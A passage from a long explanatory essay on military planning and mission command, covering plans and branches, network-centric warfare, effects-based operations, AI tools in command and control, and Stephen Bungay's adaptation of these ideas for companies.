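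The game also has no real equivalent of d. If two players give different answers, neither suffers for it, whereas two battalions that attack at different times may both be beaten. ELICIT therefore tests how well groups share information, but not how well people who are free to act avoid interfering with each other. The software also put the hierarchy at a disadvantage by hiding most of the clues from its members. An army can keep a strict chain of command and still let everyone see the same information, as modern armies try to do with shared digital pictures of the battlefield.

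A much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that flat networks are always better at solving problems. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) tested seven communication networks with 1,620 people, and reported benefits from more centralized networks on tasks that required groups to give up one poor solution and find a very different one. But a person at the centre of a communication network only passes on information, and doesn't necessarily have authority over the others.

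## Why plan if plans will change?

Armies that expect subordinates to depart from the plan still work hard on writing one. People who find this odd tend to quote Moltke the Elder or Dwight Eisenhower. Neither was arguing against planning, though both seem to say that plans are useless.

### What Moltke and Eisenhower meant

Moltke is popularly quoted as saying "No plan survives contact with the enemy." In the original passage, from his 1871 essay "On Strategy" (reprinted on the quotation site WIST), Moltke wrote that a battle changes the situation so much that "no human acumen is able to see beyond the first battle". The popular version omits his words "with any certainty" and refers to any enemy instead of the enemy's main force, so it seems to cover every skirmish. Moltke also warned that an army can hardly ever make up for a mistake in where it first assembles, and said that a staff can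 work out the assembly long in advance. He wanted a thorough plan up to the first great battle and new decisions after it. The German mobilization timetables of 1914 followed his advice to plan thoroughly up to that battle.

On 14 November 1957, President Eisenhower told a conference of civilians who would take up government posts in an emergency that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" (Eisenhower Library). He said he had heard this long ago in the army. Hely (2019), in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything*, retells the story that led up to the remark. Before the First World War, American officers trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided that the region had nothing to do with the U.S. Army and switched to maps of America, but a few years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

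The story doesn't quite fit the moral, since the old maps would have been useful in themselves. Eisenhower explains the point more clearly in an extract in Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*. He says that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first step is to throw the plans out of the window and start again, but people who haven't been planning can't start again intelligently. He was still defending planning in January 1959, when he called it indispensable and regretted that so many people thought it a little phony (Eisenhower, 1959, *Remarks at Annual Dinner of the Association of State Planning and Development*).

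### What planning leaves behind

Suppose the brigade at the river gives up its plan at 04:30 because the bridge is down. It still has two battalions close to the enemy and guns within range. The staff knows how long the march to the river takes and which tracks can carry trucks. If the staff has done its work, it has also checked some of the plan's assumptions, for example that the enemy will wait until dawn to withdraw. The commanders have talked the operation through and know one another's concerns. The brigade may even have a branch plan ready for crossing at the ford.

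Some of what planning produces remains useful longer than the rest when the plan changes. The length of a road stays the same, but troops positioned for the old plan may be in the wrong place for the new one. Shared understanding is the easiest to lose, because it exists only in the people who did the planning. In *A Recognitional Planning Model*, John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, and the psychologist Gary Klein describe large American headquarters staffs they observed, in which one section drew up a concept, a second turned it into an order and a third ran the operation. Much of the understanding was lost at each handover. The officers running the operation often ignored the documents they received, because they had not taken part in the planning and did not know the reasons behind them.

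### From mission to order

The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) is a separate planning manual that replaced chapters of a broader one. *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (Bryant, 2005), a study for the Canadian forces, lists the seven steps of the standard procedure. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (different ways of doing the job), tests each one, and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the orders. Joint headquarters (those commanding more than one service) use nearly the same steps. NDU Press (2017) reports that joint planners dropped their separate terms for unhurried and crisis planning that year and now use the same framework for both.

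In mission analysis, the brigade's staff works out what its orders require, including tasks the orders do not mention, such as directing traffic at the bridge. It also lists its assumptions, such as that the bridge is standing.

The staff tests a course of action by *wargaming* it. One officer moves the brigade's units on the map, another plays the enemy, and they take turns. Suppose the officer playing the enemy blows up the bridge, and the staff discovers that the ford, the obvious alternative, comes out where its own guns are firing. In the Canadian procedure, the commander ranks the problems the wargame reveals, and the staff prepares branches for the most important. It may also prepare *sequels*, follow-on operations chosen according to how the current one ends. The brigade might have one sequel for destroying a trapped enemy and another for pursuing one that escaped.

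A branch is no use if the commander learns too late that it is needed. Staffs therefore mark *decision points*, the times or places where the commander will have to choose, and tie each one to the information the choice depends on. Suppose the track to the ford leaves the eastern track at a farm that the battalion will pass at 03:40. The brigade has to choose between the bridge and the ford by then, so scouts have to report on the bridge before that. If they report at 04:15 and the battalion needs the ford, it has to march back to the farm. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists a template and a matrix for such decisions as products of course-of-action development, so Marine staffs should have both before they choose a plan.

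Once an operation has begun, there is rarely time for a seven-step planning process. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a handbook for staffs, describes a faster procedure for finding a good enough response in time. The officers on duty compare events with the expectations set out in the order and decide whether the difference matters. If it does, they work out one response that fits the commander's intent, check it with the people responsible for guns, supplies and intelligence, and send out a short order containing only the changes.

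### Which branches deserve preparation?

If five things might each go wrong, there are 32 possible combinations, and no staff can prepare for all of them. Planners have to ask how likely each event is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm preparation would prevent.

Take a larger river with no ford. If the bridge is down and nobody has prepared for it, engineers need 36 hours to bring up equipment and build another. If they have already loaded the equipment and have a place in the column, they need 12. The staff thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the bridge is down. The average saving from preparing the branch is:

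0.3 × (36 − 12) = 7.2 hours

The table compares this with two other branches, using invented figures.

| Event | Probability | Delay if unprepared | Delay if prepared | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is down | 0.3 | 36 hours | 12 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Rain softens the approach road | 0.6 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 0.6 hours |
| The enemy counterattacks at the crossing | 0.05 | 72 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |

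Rain is the most likely of the three but deserves the least preparation, because the staff can do little about it in advance and the delay it causes is short.

The staff then has to subtract any delay the branch causes. If the engineers' trucks hold up the rest of the column by two hours whether or not anyone needs them, the bridge branch saves a net 5.2 hours on average. Preparing it also takes staff time and keeps the engineers away from other places where they might have been useful, and these losses are harder to measure. Using a branch can also do harm, as marching through the Netherlands would have done to Germany in 1914 if Liège had held out.

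Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, would object to the 0.3, because he argues in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000) that officers usually lack the experience to put meaningful numbers on their uncertainty. He is probably right, but the staff doesn't need an exact number. Preparation takes two hours and saves 24 if the bridge is down, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the bridge is down is above 2/24, or about 8 percent. An officer who can't say whether the chance is 20 or 40 percent may still be sure that it is more than 8.

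A bigger problem is that the average time saved doesn't show whether the brigade will arrive before a deadline. Suppose the enemy will escape in 24 hours. Without the branch, the brigade has a 70 percent chance of catching him, because it needs the bridge to be standing, but with the branch it catches him either way. If he will escape in ten hours, the branch still saves 7.2 hours on average but doesn't change the result, because 12 hours is also too late.

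Sending scouts may delay the brigade less than either choice. If they can report before the engineers' trucks have to join the column, the brigade loses the two hours only when the bridge is down. That saves another 1.4 hours on average (0.7 × 2), minus any delay from sending the scouts.

Preparing a branch in advance gains nothing if the brigade could improvise the same response just as quickly after the event. Preparation is most valuable when something has to be done early, such as loading equipment or reserving a road, and when it helps with several different events. For example, the engineers' equipment would also be useful if the bridge was still standing at dawn but the enemy destroyed it after half the brigade had crossed.

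### Do staffs plan as the manuals tell them to?

Schmitt and Klein drew on observations of army, navy and Marine command posts going back to 1995, and found that most staffs ignored the official planning procedure unless someone was checking. Bryant cites similar findings about U.S. Army planning teams that knew the procedure well but found it too complicated for the time they had. In the version Schmitt and Klein describe, mission analysis alone had 17 steps.

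Slow planning takes time away from subordinates, who have to make their own plans. Under American doctrine, commanders should use no more than a third of the time available and leave the rest to the levels below. If an attack is due in 24 hours, and the division, brigade and battalion each take a third of what remains, the companies get about seven hours, but if each takes half, they get three.

Critics most want to drop the step of comparing several courses of action. Hurried staffs often developed one seriously and added two poor ones because the manual required three. Bryant also reports the criticism that staffs compare the options before working any of them out well enough for the comparison to mean much.

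Schmitt and Klein proposed a method closer to what experienced officers already did. The commander works out the mission and a rough course of action together, because trying out a solution helps clarify the problem. The staff then looks for flaws, fills in the details, and wargames this one plan against several things the enemy might do. If it fails, they fix it or start again with what they have learned. In one case, four officers at a division headquarters used this approach to write a revised order in 35 minutes, correcting the plan as they wrote it down.

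The two men never saw a wargame lead a staff to reject a course of action. They concluded that bad plans had failed before the wargame and that wargaming was mainly useful as a rehearsal. They may be right, but a staff might also be reluctant to reject a plan that its own commander devised.

Thunholm turned the idea into a method for the Swedish armed forces and tested it against their standard procedure, which had 21 steps and required three detailed courses of action. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments. Officers using his method decided significantly faster, and their plans were about as good on average in the first experiment and better in the second. They also felt less time pressure and more confidence, and rated the method almost twice as highly as the standard procedure (5.1 against 2.7). About 90 percent of the participants committed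 to a course of action earlier than the procedure prescribed.

This is the best evidence that the full comparison wastes time, although Thunholm was testing his own invention, and judges scored the plans without testing them against an enemy. Greater confidence is an advantage only if it is justified. In 2003, a brigade staff assembled by the U.S. Army for a two-week trial of Schmitt and Klein's method estimated that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the usual procedure. They were relying on their memories of the usual procedure, since no second staff did the same work the old way. Some of them also noticed that they were rushing through mission analysis to get to the solution.

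None of this shows that armies could do without a standard procedure. Thunholm gives three reasons for having one: to make better decisions, to serve as a checklist, and to let any trained officer join an unfamiliar staff and be useful at once. His experiments did not measure how much this last benefit matters in a war, when staff officers are killed or collapse from exhaustion. Wallin, in *Rethinking military planning*, writes that Swedish units use Thunholm's method mainly at lower tactical levels, where there is less to coordinate.

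The faster methods also depend on the commander having seen something similar before. Bryant describes a study of nuclear power station crews who handled simulated emergencies partly by recognizing what was wrong and partly by applying responses prepared beforehand. Their quick decisions seem to have relied on slow planning done earlier. A commander facing an unfamiliar kind of war will recognize less, and so has more reason to work through several options.

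### Holding on too long and changing too often

People who have worked hard on a plan do not like to give it up. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students allocate a company's research money. When a division did badly after being funded, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. A commander who has devised a plan and defended it to his superiors has at least as much reason to think that one more attack will make it work.

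Schmitt and Klein advise having the people who made the plan carry it out, because they understand it best. But those people are also the most attached to it. A fresh officer brought in to judge the plan would be less attached to it but would also understand it less well.

A staff can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it stop. It is easier to write "If the second battalion has not reached the railway by 07:00, the first goes no further" the night before than to think of it at 07:15, when the first battalion has already taken losses. The staff in the 2003 trial also used a "PreMortem", an exercise in which everyone imagines that the plan has failed and explains why. The exercise makes criticism part of the job, so a junior officer can point out a flaw without seeming disloyal. The staff liked it enough to run it in every round, and moved it earlier each time. When a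 new order forced them to change their plan drastically, they showed little of the usual reluctance to do so, though the trial can't show whether the exercise was the reason.

Dropping plans too readily also does damage, because units end up with outdated or conflicting orders. Suppose a division issues a new plan, and the brigade, battalion and company headquarters each in turn need two hours to turn it into their own orders. The platoons receive their orders six hours after the division issued the plan. If the division changes the plan every four hours, every order is out of date by the time it reaches the platoons. And if one brigade passes orders down faster than its neighbour, the two will be carrying out different plans at the same time.

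Frequent changes make a plan hard to carry out well, even though each one might improve it on paper. Schmitt and Klein observed that a good plan carried out well beats a better one carried out badly. Subordinates may also learn to wait before acting on an order, because it will probably change.

The division therefore needs a stronger reason to change the plan for everyone than to change it for one battalion. Sending the first battalion to the ford affects that battalion, the gunners and perhaps the second battalion, and a short order to those three is enough. Moving the whole attack to another part of the river affects thousands of people, some of whom will not hear about it in time. Before making such a change, a headquarters should estimate when the last unit will be able to act on it, and ask whether the reason for it will still hold by then.

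## Can information technology abolish friction?

If a headquarters could reach every unit at once, it could change its plan without leaving some units to carry out the old one. Armies have hoped for this since the electric telegraph. Each new device has also raised the larger hope that a commander who can see the whole battle as it happens will not have to worry about friction. Watts considers friction structural and expects that hope to fail every time, but parts of it have come true.

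### A wire at the commander's back

William Sherman, whom Grant sent against Johnston's army in 1864, thought nobody could exaggerate the telegraph's value in war. In *Sherman on Signals*, he recalls that Grant knew exactly how things stood with him almost every day that year, although the wires between them ran for more than 1,500 miles. But a Confederate army once got between Sherman and his post at Allatoona and broke the wires, so his signallers had to send a vital message over the enemy's heads with flags.

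Moltke the Elder was just as keen on the telegraph. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he used it to synchronize the opening moves of the wars of 1864 and 1866 from his office in Berlin. But he also warned, in a passage quoted by the blog post *An audacious decision can be arrived at by one man only* (2016), that the unluckiest supreme commander is one who has to account for his plans every hour, either to a delegate at his headquarters or through "a telegraph wire attached to his back". Such a commander can no longer decide quickly or take bold risks.

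Moltke worried more about the telegraph line between a general and his king and government than about the lines from his own office to the armies. According to Rosseels, he also relied on a "directed telescope", a group of carefully chosen young officers who went to the front and reported back.

Schlieffen expected much more from the new equipment. MH (2025), in *The Mind of Alfred von Schlieffen in Quotes*, reprints his description of a "modern Alexander" who sits in a comfortable chair far behind the fighting, with telephones at hand and the entire battlefield on a map in front of him. But the map depended on up-to-date reports, and in 1914 the OHL's links failed as the armies marched farther away. Citino blames the static telegraph network, which made it nearly impossible to control huge armies during a mobile offensive. German cavalry divisions carried radios, but *The Auftragstaktik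 Problem* notes that these had a very limited range and that cavalry commanders disliked them.

### From shared information to self-synchronization

In 1996 Admiral William Owens, a former vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how new sensors, communications and precise weapons could work together as a "system of systems". Two years later, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published an article on what they called *network-centric warfare*. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes the concept's appeal as the "tempting promise" of eliminating Clausewitz's fog of war.

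The theory is a chain of causes. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists the steps that the U.S. Defense Department gave Congress in 2001:

1. Networked forces share more information.
2. Sharing gives them better information and a common picture of the situation.
3. The common picture lets units work together and *self-synchronize* (coordinate with each other without waiting for headquarters to arrange it), and lets commanders decide faster.
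4. All this makes missions much more likely to succeed.

At the river, for example, everyone might have the same digital map. When the first battalion finds the bridge down, it marks the ford as its new route. The gunners see this and move their fire, and the second battalion sees that its neighbour will be late and waits. The two-battalion model also suggests that sharing information this way could help a lot.

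But any step in the chain can fail. A network spreads an old report that the bridge is standing as fast as a new one. Two commanders can look at the same symbols and draw different conclusions, as the commanders in Shattuck's study did with the same situation reports. And a map of the units' positions doesn't show how much they depend on each other, so the units would still need the commander's intent.

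David Alberts, Garstka and Frederick Stein promised only "a degree of self-synchronization" in their 1999 book, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*. Alberts and Richard Hayes went further in *Power to the Edge* (2003), arguing that a group could accomplish a mission without a single commander.

Smith (2010), in *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War*, objects that these writers treat command as little more than deciding and controlling. Smith, an Australian lieutenant colonel, studied Frederick the Great, Napoleon and Eisenhower, and concluded that command also requires qualities such as nerve, expertise and a sense of how to present oneself to the troops. Three cases can't prove that every army needs such a commander, but a data link does little to get frightened or exhausted soldiers to move.

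### Choosing actions for their effects

The other ambitious idea of the period was *effects-based operations*, which meant choosing actions for their effects on the enemy as a system. Its best-known advocate, the U.S. Air Force officer David Deptula, had helped plan the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. He wanted to stop Iraq's air-defence centres from working. This took fewer bombs than destroying them, so aircraft could attack more centres at once. He also wrote that some Iraqi managers shut down their own power stations to avoid being bombed, a success that would not appear in a count of destroyed stations.

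In this modest form, the idea is close to mission command because it focuses on the purpose of an action. Its supporters soon became more ambitious. *Implementation of Network-Centric War (NCW)* (2006), a summary of an official American booklet, defines effects-based operations as actions aimed at "shaping the behavior of friends, neutrals, and foes". Planners at U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for all the services, tried to map an enemy country as a web of political, military, economic and social connections and work out where to apply pressure.

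A chain of predicted reactions becomes less likely to work as it gets longer. Suppose bombing is meant to cut off the electricity, anger the public, make the public blame its own government, and force the government to give in. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the one before it has, the chance that the whole chain works is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Engineers can estimate the chance of the first step from a diagram of the power grid, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how the public and the government will react.

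### Trials in exercises and in war

In May 2003 the U.S. Army tested its first Stryker brigade at a training centre in Louisiana. According to Government Executive's *Army's lightweight Stryker brigade to get tested in Iraq* (2003), its vehicles weighed 19 tons, compared with 70 for an American tank. The brigade had three times as many scouts as a traditional one, four reconnaissance drones, and a wireless network that could send what they saw to every squad within minutes. The theory was that soldiers who knew where the enemy was would need less armour.

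Researchers at RAND compared the Stryker brigade's attack on a mock town with attacks by light infantry brigades that lacked the network. By their measure, information quality rose from about 10 percent to about 80 percent. The light infantry had lost about ten soldiers for every enemy casualty, while the Stryker brigade lost about one. But the Stryker brigade also had armoured vehicles and many more scouts, so the comparison can't show how much of this large improvement came from the network. To find out, the army would have needed to run the same brigade through the attack several times with the network on and several times with it off.

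RAND later compared three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. One had few digital links, and the other two were Stryker brigades. This test was more realistic but even less controlled, because the units served one after another and the insurgency changed during that time.

In the summer of 2002, the Millennium Challenge exercise pitted the new methods against an opponent who was free to choose his own tactics. Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on it, combining live troops with computer simulation and involving some 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a fictional Persian Gulf state. The American side knocked out his communication towers and cables, expecting him to switch to satellite and mobile phones that it could listen to. He used motorcycle messengers instead, and gave his subordinates general guidance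 while leaving the details to them. When the American fleet approached, he attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 ships.

The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up command in protest. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the troops would otherwise have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise. That was a good reason to start again, but it did not make the eventual American victory evidence for the new methods. The sinkings depended on the assumptions of a simulation, so real ships might have survived. The mistaken prediction about the phones is stronger evidence against those methods, because the planners had chosen that target for its effect on the enemy's behaviour.

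The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 tested network-centric warfare against a real enemy. Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues examined the U.S. V Corps and its 3rd Infantry Division in *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, and credited better communications with faster decisions and a better coordinated advance. The study's sponsor, a Pentagon office that Cebrowski ran during the invasion, was also promoting network-centric warfare.

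Commanders further down the hierarchy had much worse information. David Talbot described one example in *Technology Review* in 2004. On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured an important bridge over the Euphrates with about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 other armoured fighting vehicles. He had almost no information about the defenders. That night he received a warning that one Iraqi brigade was coming. Three came, with at least 25 tanks, 70 armoured personnel carriers and 5,000 soldiers. Formations this large should have been the easiest targets for American sensors to find. Researchers found that headquarters at division level and above often had a good picture of the enemy, but little of that information reached the front. Some units had outrun their radio relays and had to stop to receive data.

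Marcone's battalion won anyway, because it had heavy tanks and well-trained crews. If it had traded its armour for information that never arrived, it might have lost.

In July 2006 Israel went to war with Hezbollah, an armed group in Lebanon. Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was an air force general, and at first he relied mainly on bombing to change the behaviour of Hezbollah and the Lebanese government. The air force quickly destroyed many of Hezbollah's long-range rocket launchers, whose positions it already knew. But Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last day. Most were short-range rockets fired from small, well-hidden launchers.

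In *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008), a study for the U.S. Army, Matt Matthews partly blamed Israel's poor performance in the 2006 Lebanon war on a doctrine that drew on effects-based operations. The Israeli army had adopted it only a few months earlier, and many officers could not understand its language. Some commanders also stayed in command posts with video screens instead of joining their troops in Lebanon. But the doctrine was probably one of several causes. The ground forces had spent years policing the Palestinian territories, the reserves had trained too little, and the government kept changing its mind about a ground offensive.

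### The argument over effects-based operations

In August 2008, General James Mattis, a Marine who had taken charge of Joint Forces Command in 2007, told the command to stop using effects-based operations and the related systems analysis. He wrote that people had "misapplied and overextended" the idea until it did more harm than good. It assumed that planners could predict how a complex system would react, and it required more knowledge than anyone could have. It also encouraged headquarters to manage everything from the centre and obscured clear orders with jargon. Mattis cited Israel's experience in Lebanon. He accepted that some of the techniques worked for choosing targets in closed systems such as power grids.

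Air force officers thought General James Mattis had banned a good idea because some people had applied it badly. In a 2009 article, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews argued that effects-based planning had proved itself in combat since 1991, and that the elaborate analysis added by Joint Forces Command had caused the trouble. In their view, a commander can think about effects without claiming to know the future.

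They have a good case for the modest version, since a planner can hardly choose targets sensibly without asking what hitting them is supposed to achieve. But their examples come mainly from wars in which the United States was far stronger than its enemy, and a strong air force can survive many wrong predictions. Mattis's objection applies to plans that depend on a particular enemy reaction. Those plans need a branch for when the enemy does something else, and a staff that trusts its model too much will not see the need for one.

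### Locating forces and passing orders

Technology has reduced some of an army's uncertainties much more than others, most of all uncertainty about where its own forces are. Schwarzkopf lost track of his leading troops in 1991, but by 2003 many American vehicles carried Blue Force Tracker, a device that reported their positions by satellite and displayed them on a map.

Ukraine has gone much further since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes how a digital map called DELTA grew into a system that serves the whole Ukrainian military. One of its applications searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA exchanged data with 15 command systems from ten countries.

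Drones have made it very dangerous to gather vehicles near the front, so both armies hide, use decoys and move in small groups. The forces that remain unseen are therefore those best at hiding. An army can also locate an object precisely and still misidentify it. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that their systems had classified as enemy missiles.

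Orders between a division headquarters and the trenches also now take seconds, rather than Lossberg's eight to ten hours, as long as the link works. But an enemy can attack the link. The American analyst Daniel Patt told Congress that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. Both armies now also fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, because radio jamming can't affect a cable.

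A network that everyone uses can fail for everyone at once, even without enemy action. On 24 July 2025 the Starlink satellite service went down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander reported that it had stopped along the entire front. Units learn to manage without contact when they lose it often, so a unit that rarely loses it may not know what to do.

### Interpreting reports and predicting the enemy

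Computers have made it much faster to sort reports. Matei and Reed write that the American military once needed 12 hours to process satellite images into recommended targets, and that a system called Maven now does it in under a minute. The whole response speeds up much less, because people still have to check the target, decide and pass on the order. If those steps take four hours, the total falls from 16 hours to about four, and any further improvement has to come from making those steps faster.

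Matei and Reed cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that more information improves people's decisions only up to a point, after which decisions get worse. Matei and Reed therefore want AI to condense the large volume of data going up the hierarchy and send each unit only the little it needs.

The difficulty is knowing what information a unit needs. Software that filtered information by relevance to the current plan would probably have left out the artillery at the river, as the detailed order did. A filter that depends on the plan works worst when the plan has failed, unless it also uses the commander's intent and lets subordinates look up what it has filtered out.

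In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) worries about software that does more than filter information. An agent built on a large language model could take a drone's video, a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel, choose which to rely on, send another sensor to check, and give an officer its conclusion. Davidovic argues that this moves the interpretation from people to the software, so the officer who approves the result has not really judged it. A human intelligence section also gives its commander conclusions, but the commander can question the people who reached them and hold them responsible. It is unclear how widely armies use agents this way, but the U.S. Defense Department promised in a January 2026 strategy to develop them for everything from planning campaigns to attacking targets.

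Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, are more optimistic. They expect AI to support mission command if every soldier learns how the software uses data and how an enemy could manipulate it. This training would help officers notice an implausible answer, though noticing it may take longer than the few seconds the software saves them.

Technology has helped least with predicting what an adversary will do. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and surprised the defenders, although drones and satellites were watching the border. *The Guardian* later reported on captured documents in which Russian units had warned of such an attack for months. The Russian command had this warning but did not prepare well enough to stop the attack. Better sensors would have shown it more troops near the border, but it would still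 have had to guess their purpose.

Programs that draft plans have the same limit. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran experiments in which software and human teams proposed solutions to battle-management problems. The Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were workable, while the best software took far less time and 97 percent of its options were workable. After an earlier round, a general had said that some of the software's proposals would not have worked. The comparison favors the software because it uses only the best of several programs, but the speed is impressive. However, matching available aircraft to known targets is a well-defined problem, and solving it quickly does not show what the enemy will do next.

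McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, imagine a more ambitious tool for the U.S. Army that updates plans continuously and prepares branches and sequels as the battle changes. In one of their fictional scenes, the enemy jams a major's communications. His software recommends a new plan, and he expects his neighbours to adopt it too, because their software has probably recommended the same one. This would let units coordinate without talking, but only if their sensors pick up much the same information. And if the software's assessment of the enemy is wrong, every unit will make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas human commanders might have made different ones.

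### How better links invite interference

A communications link that lets a subordinate ask for help also lets a superior take over. Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) describes American company commanders in Vietnam fighting on the ground while their battalion, brigade and division commanders circled overhead in helicopters, each higher than the last. All three could talk to the company commander, who had to answer them while under fire.

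A superior who sees something going wrong on a screen is tempted to intervene, because he is responsible for the result and can stop the action with one sentence. But the screen doesn't show him how tired a company is or how deep the mud is, so he may overrule someone who has a good reason for what looks like a mistake. He also has too little time to supervise every unit. A general who spent three minutes on each of an army's 108 infantry battalions would need more than five hours to cover them once.

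In a 2025 thesis summarized by the U.S. Army, Major Salvatore Corrado argues that senior commanders who watch live data feel compelled to intervene when a subordinate does something slightly unexpected, and that subordinates then trust them less and get out of the habit of deciding. This is plausible, but the papers in the same collection are mostly arguments by serving officers, and none of the summaries reports an experiment that measured how often better data leads to more interference. Captain Esther Yoon's 2021 paper argues that linking everything to one operations centre spreads responsibility over a large staff and makes individuals reluctant to take risks.

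The damage may not show until the link breaks. Suppose a brigade commander has approved every change of route for a year. His battalions have arrived on time and rarely got in each other's way, so the arrangement seems to work. Then the enemy jams the radios, and a battalion commander who has never decided on a change of route himself has to choose between crossing a river by the bridge or by the ford.

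An army can avoid this without giving up the technology. Commanders can agree in advance which decisions headquarters keeps, such as shifting artillery fire, and can switch off the network during exercises to find out whether their subordinates manage without it. They can also use the network to send information instead of instructions. When the brigade commander sees on the screen that 1st Battalion has turned away from the bridge, it may be most useful to tell the battalion when the guns will stop.

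## Does mission command work in companies?

Most companies have reliable communications and no enemy jamming them, yet their managers also complain that plans come to nothing. In *Strategy as Intent*, the management consultant and military historian Stephen Bungay cites a survey of 125,000 managers at more than 1,000 companies, most of whom disagreed that important decisions were quickly put into action. He thinks companies should copy the Prussian army's solution.

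Bungay came to this idea while writing a book about the battle of El Alamein. Historians often attributed the German army's speed in North Africa to Rommel's genius. Bungay told the business magazine Acumen that he found this implausible, because no leader can change how 45,000 people behave overnight. He looked for a cause in the army's habits and found Auftragstaktik. In *The Art of Action* (2011) he adapts it for companies under the name "directed opportunism".

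### Three gaps

Bungay divides friction into three gaps. The definitions in the table come from Air Commodore Parton's review of the book for a Royal Air Force journal.

| Gap | It lies between | Usual response | Bungay's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What leaders would like to know and what they know | More data | Decide what matters most, and plan no further ahead than anyone can foresee |
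| Alignment | What leaders want people to do and what people do | More detailed instructions | Tell people what to achieve and why, then ask what they will do about it |
| Effects | What leaders expect actions to achieve and what the actions achieve | More controls | Let people adjust their actions within stated limits |

More data often can't close the knowledge gap, because some of what leaders want to know doesn't exist yet. O'Reilly's *Strategic Gaps*, a chapter from a book on software products, describes a chief technology officer who demanded every detail of a product that nobody had yet validated. His staff could only have given him guesses, and writing them down would have taken time away from finding out whether customers wanted the product.

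More detailed instructions are less likely to fit the situation people meet, and people lose confidence when events don't match their instructions. Employees who call a strategy unclear may ask for more detail, but Bungay thinks they need a way to choose between two goals. For example, a company might want 5 percent sales growth and a 15 percent margin, and a salesman might be able to win a large order that would bring 6 percent growth but cut the margin to 12 percent. A longer list of targets wouldn't help him decide whether to accept the order.

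The head of one technology company settled such a conflict in advance. He told all staff that the company's ultimate aim was revenue growth, but that a new technology platform had priority for the time being. When a country manager asked to borrow engineers from the platform for a few months to help a client, their manager cited this statement and refused. The call took five minutes. The client accepted a temporary fix, and the new products arrived on time.

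Adding controls causes trouble when people try to meet the measure instead of achieving the result. Parton notes Bungay's warning that budgets and scorecards can stifle initiative this way. To stay within a travel budget, for example, a manager may cancel a trip that would have saved a contract.

Bungay blames all three responses on Frederick Winslow Taylor, who argued in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that managers should work out the one right way to do each job and workers should follow it. Bungay accepts that Taylor's methods made repetitive work, such as loading pig iron onto railway cars, much more efficient, but he objects to using them where people need to know the particular circumstances. Mission command therefore has little to add to much company work, such as payroll, where clerks need correct instructions more than a statement of purpose.

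Bungay credits Moltke the Elder with seeing that leaders can give people more freedom without losing alignment, provided everyone agrees on what to achieve and why. The two-battalion model only partly supports this. Agreement about the purpose makes freedom safer, but some of the trade-off between freedom and alignment remains when units depend heavily on each other and can't talk.

### How a briefing works

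In *How to Make the Most of Your Company's Strategy*, Bungay (2011) explains his procedure through Joe, a fictional manager who is setting up a low-cost development centre in Asia for an information services company that is losing customers to cheaper rivals. Six months into the project, Joe's staff have dozens of targets but still don't know what they are trying to achieve, so he takes them through five steps.

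1. *State the intent.* The group writes down what it has to do and why. Its first serious attempt promises to "aggressively grow our revenues", which Joe considers unrealistic in a deep recession.
2. *Revise it in context.* The group works out what the managers one and two levels up want. It then settles on getting critical products to market faster, so that the sales staff can stop the loss of market share by the end of the year.
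3. *Choose measures.* One of them is market share in Asia. The group can't control this by itself, but keeps the measure because stopping the loss is the purpose of the work.
4. *Define the tasks.* There are four: identify the critical products, speed up their development, improve and support existing products, and cut costs. Joe marks the second as the "main effort". If he loses staff during the year, he will move engineers from support to development.
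5. *Set the boundaries.* The group will work as fast as it can, provided that its products meet minimum standards of quality and cost.

The group's first list of constraints included "competitor activity". Bungay calls this a difficulty for the group to overcome, rather than a boundary. A boundary rules out some ways of reaching the goal, as a ban on entering a shelled area does for a battalion.

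Each of Joe's managers then takes one task and repeats the procedure with their own staff. The table shows how the goal is passed down two levels.

| | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technology group, above Joe | Develop and support a coherent product line that is easy to service | So that sales and marketing can increase revenue |
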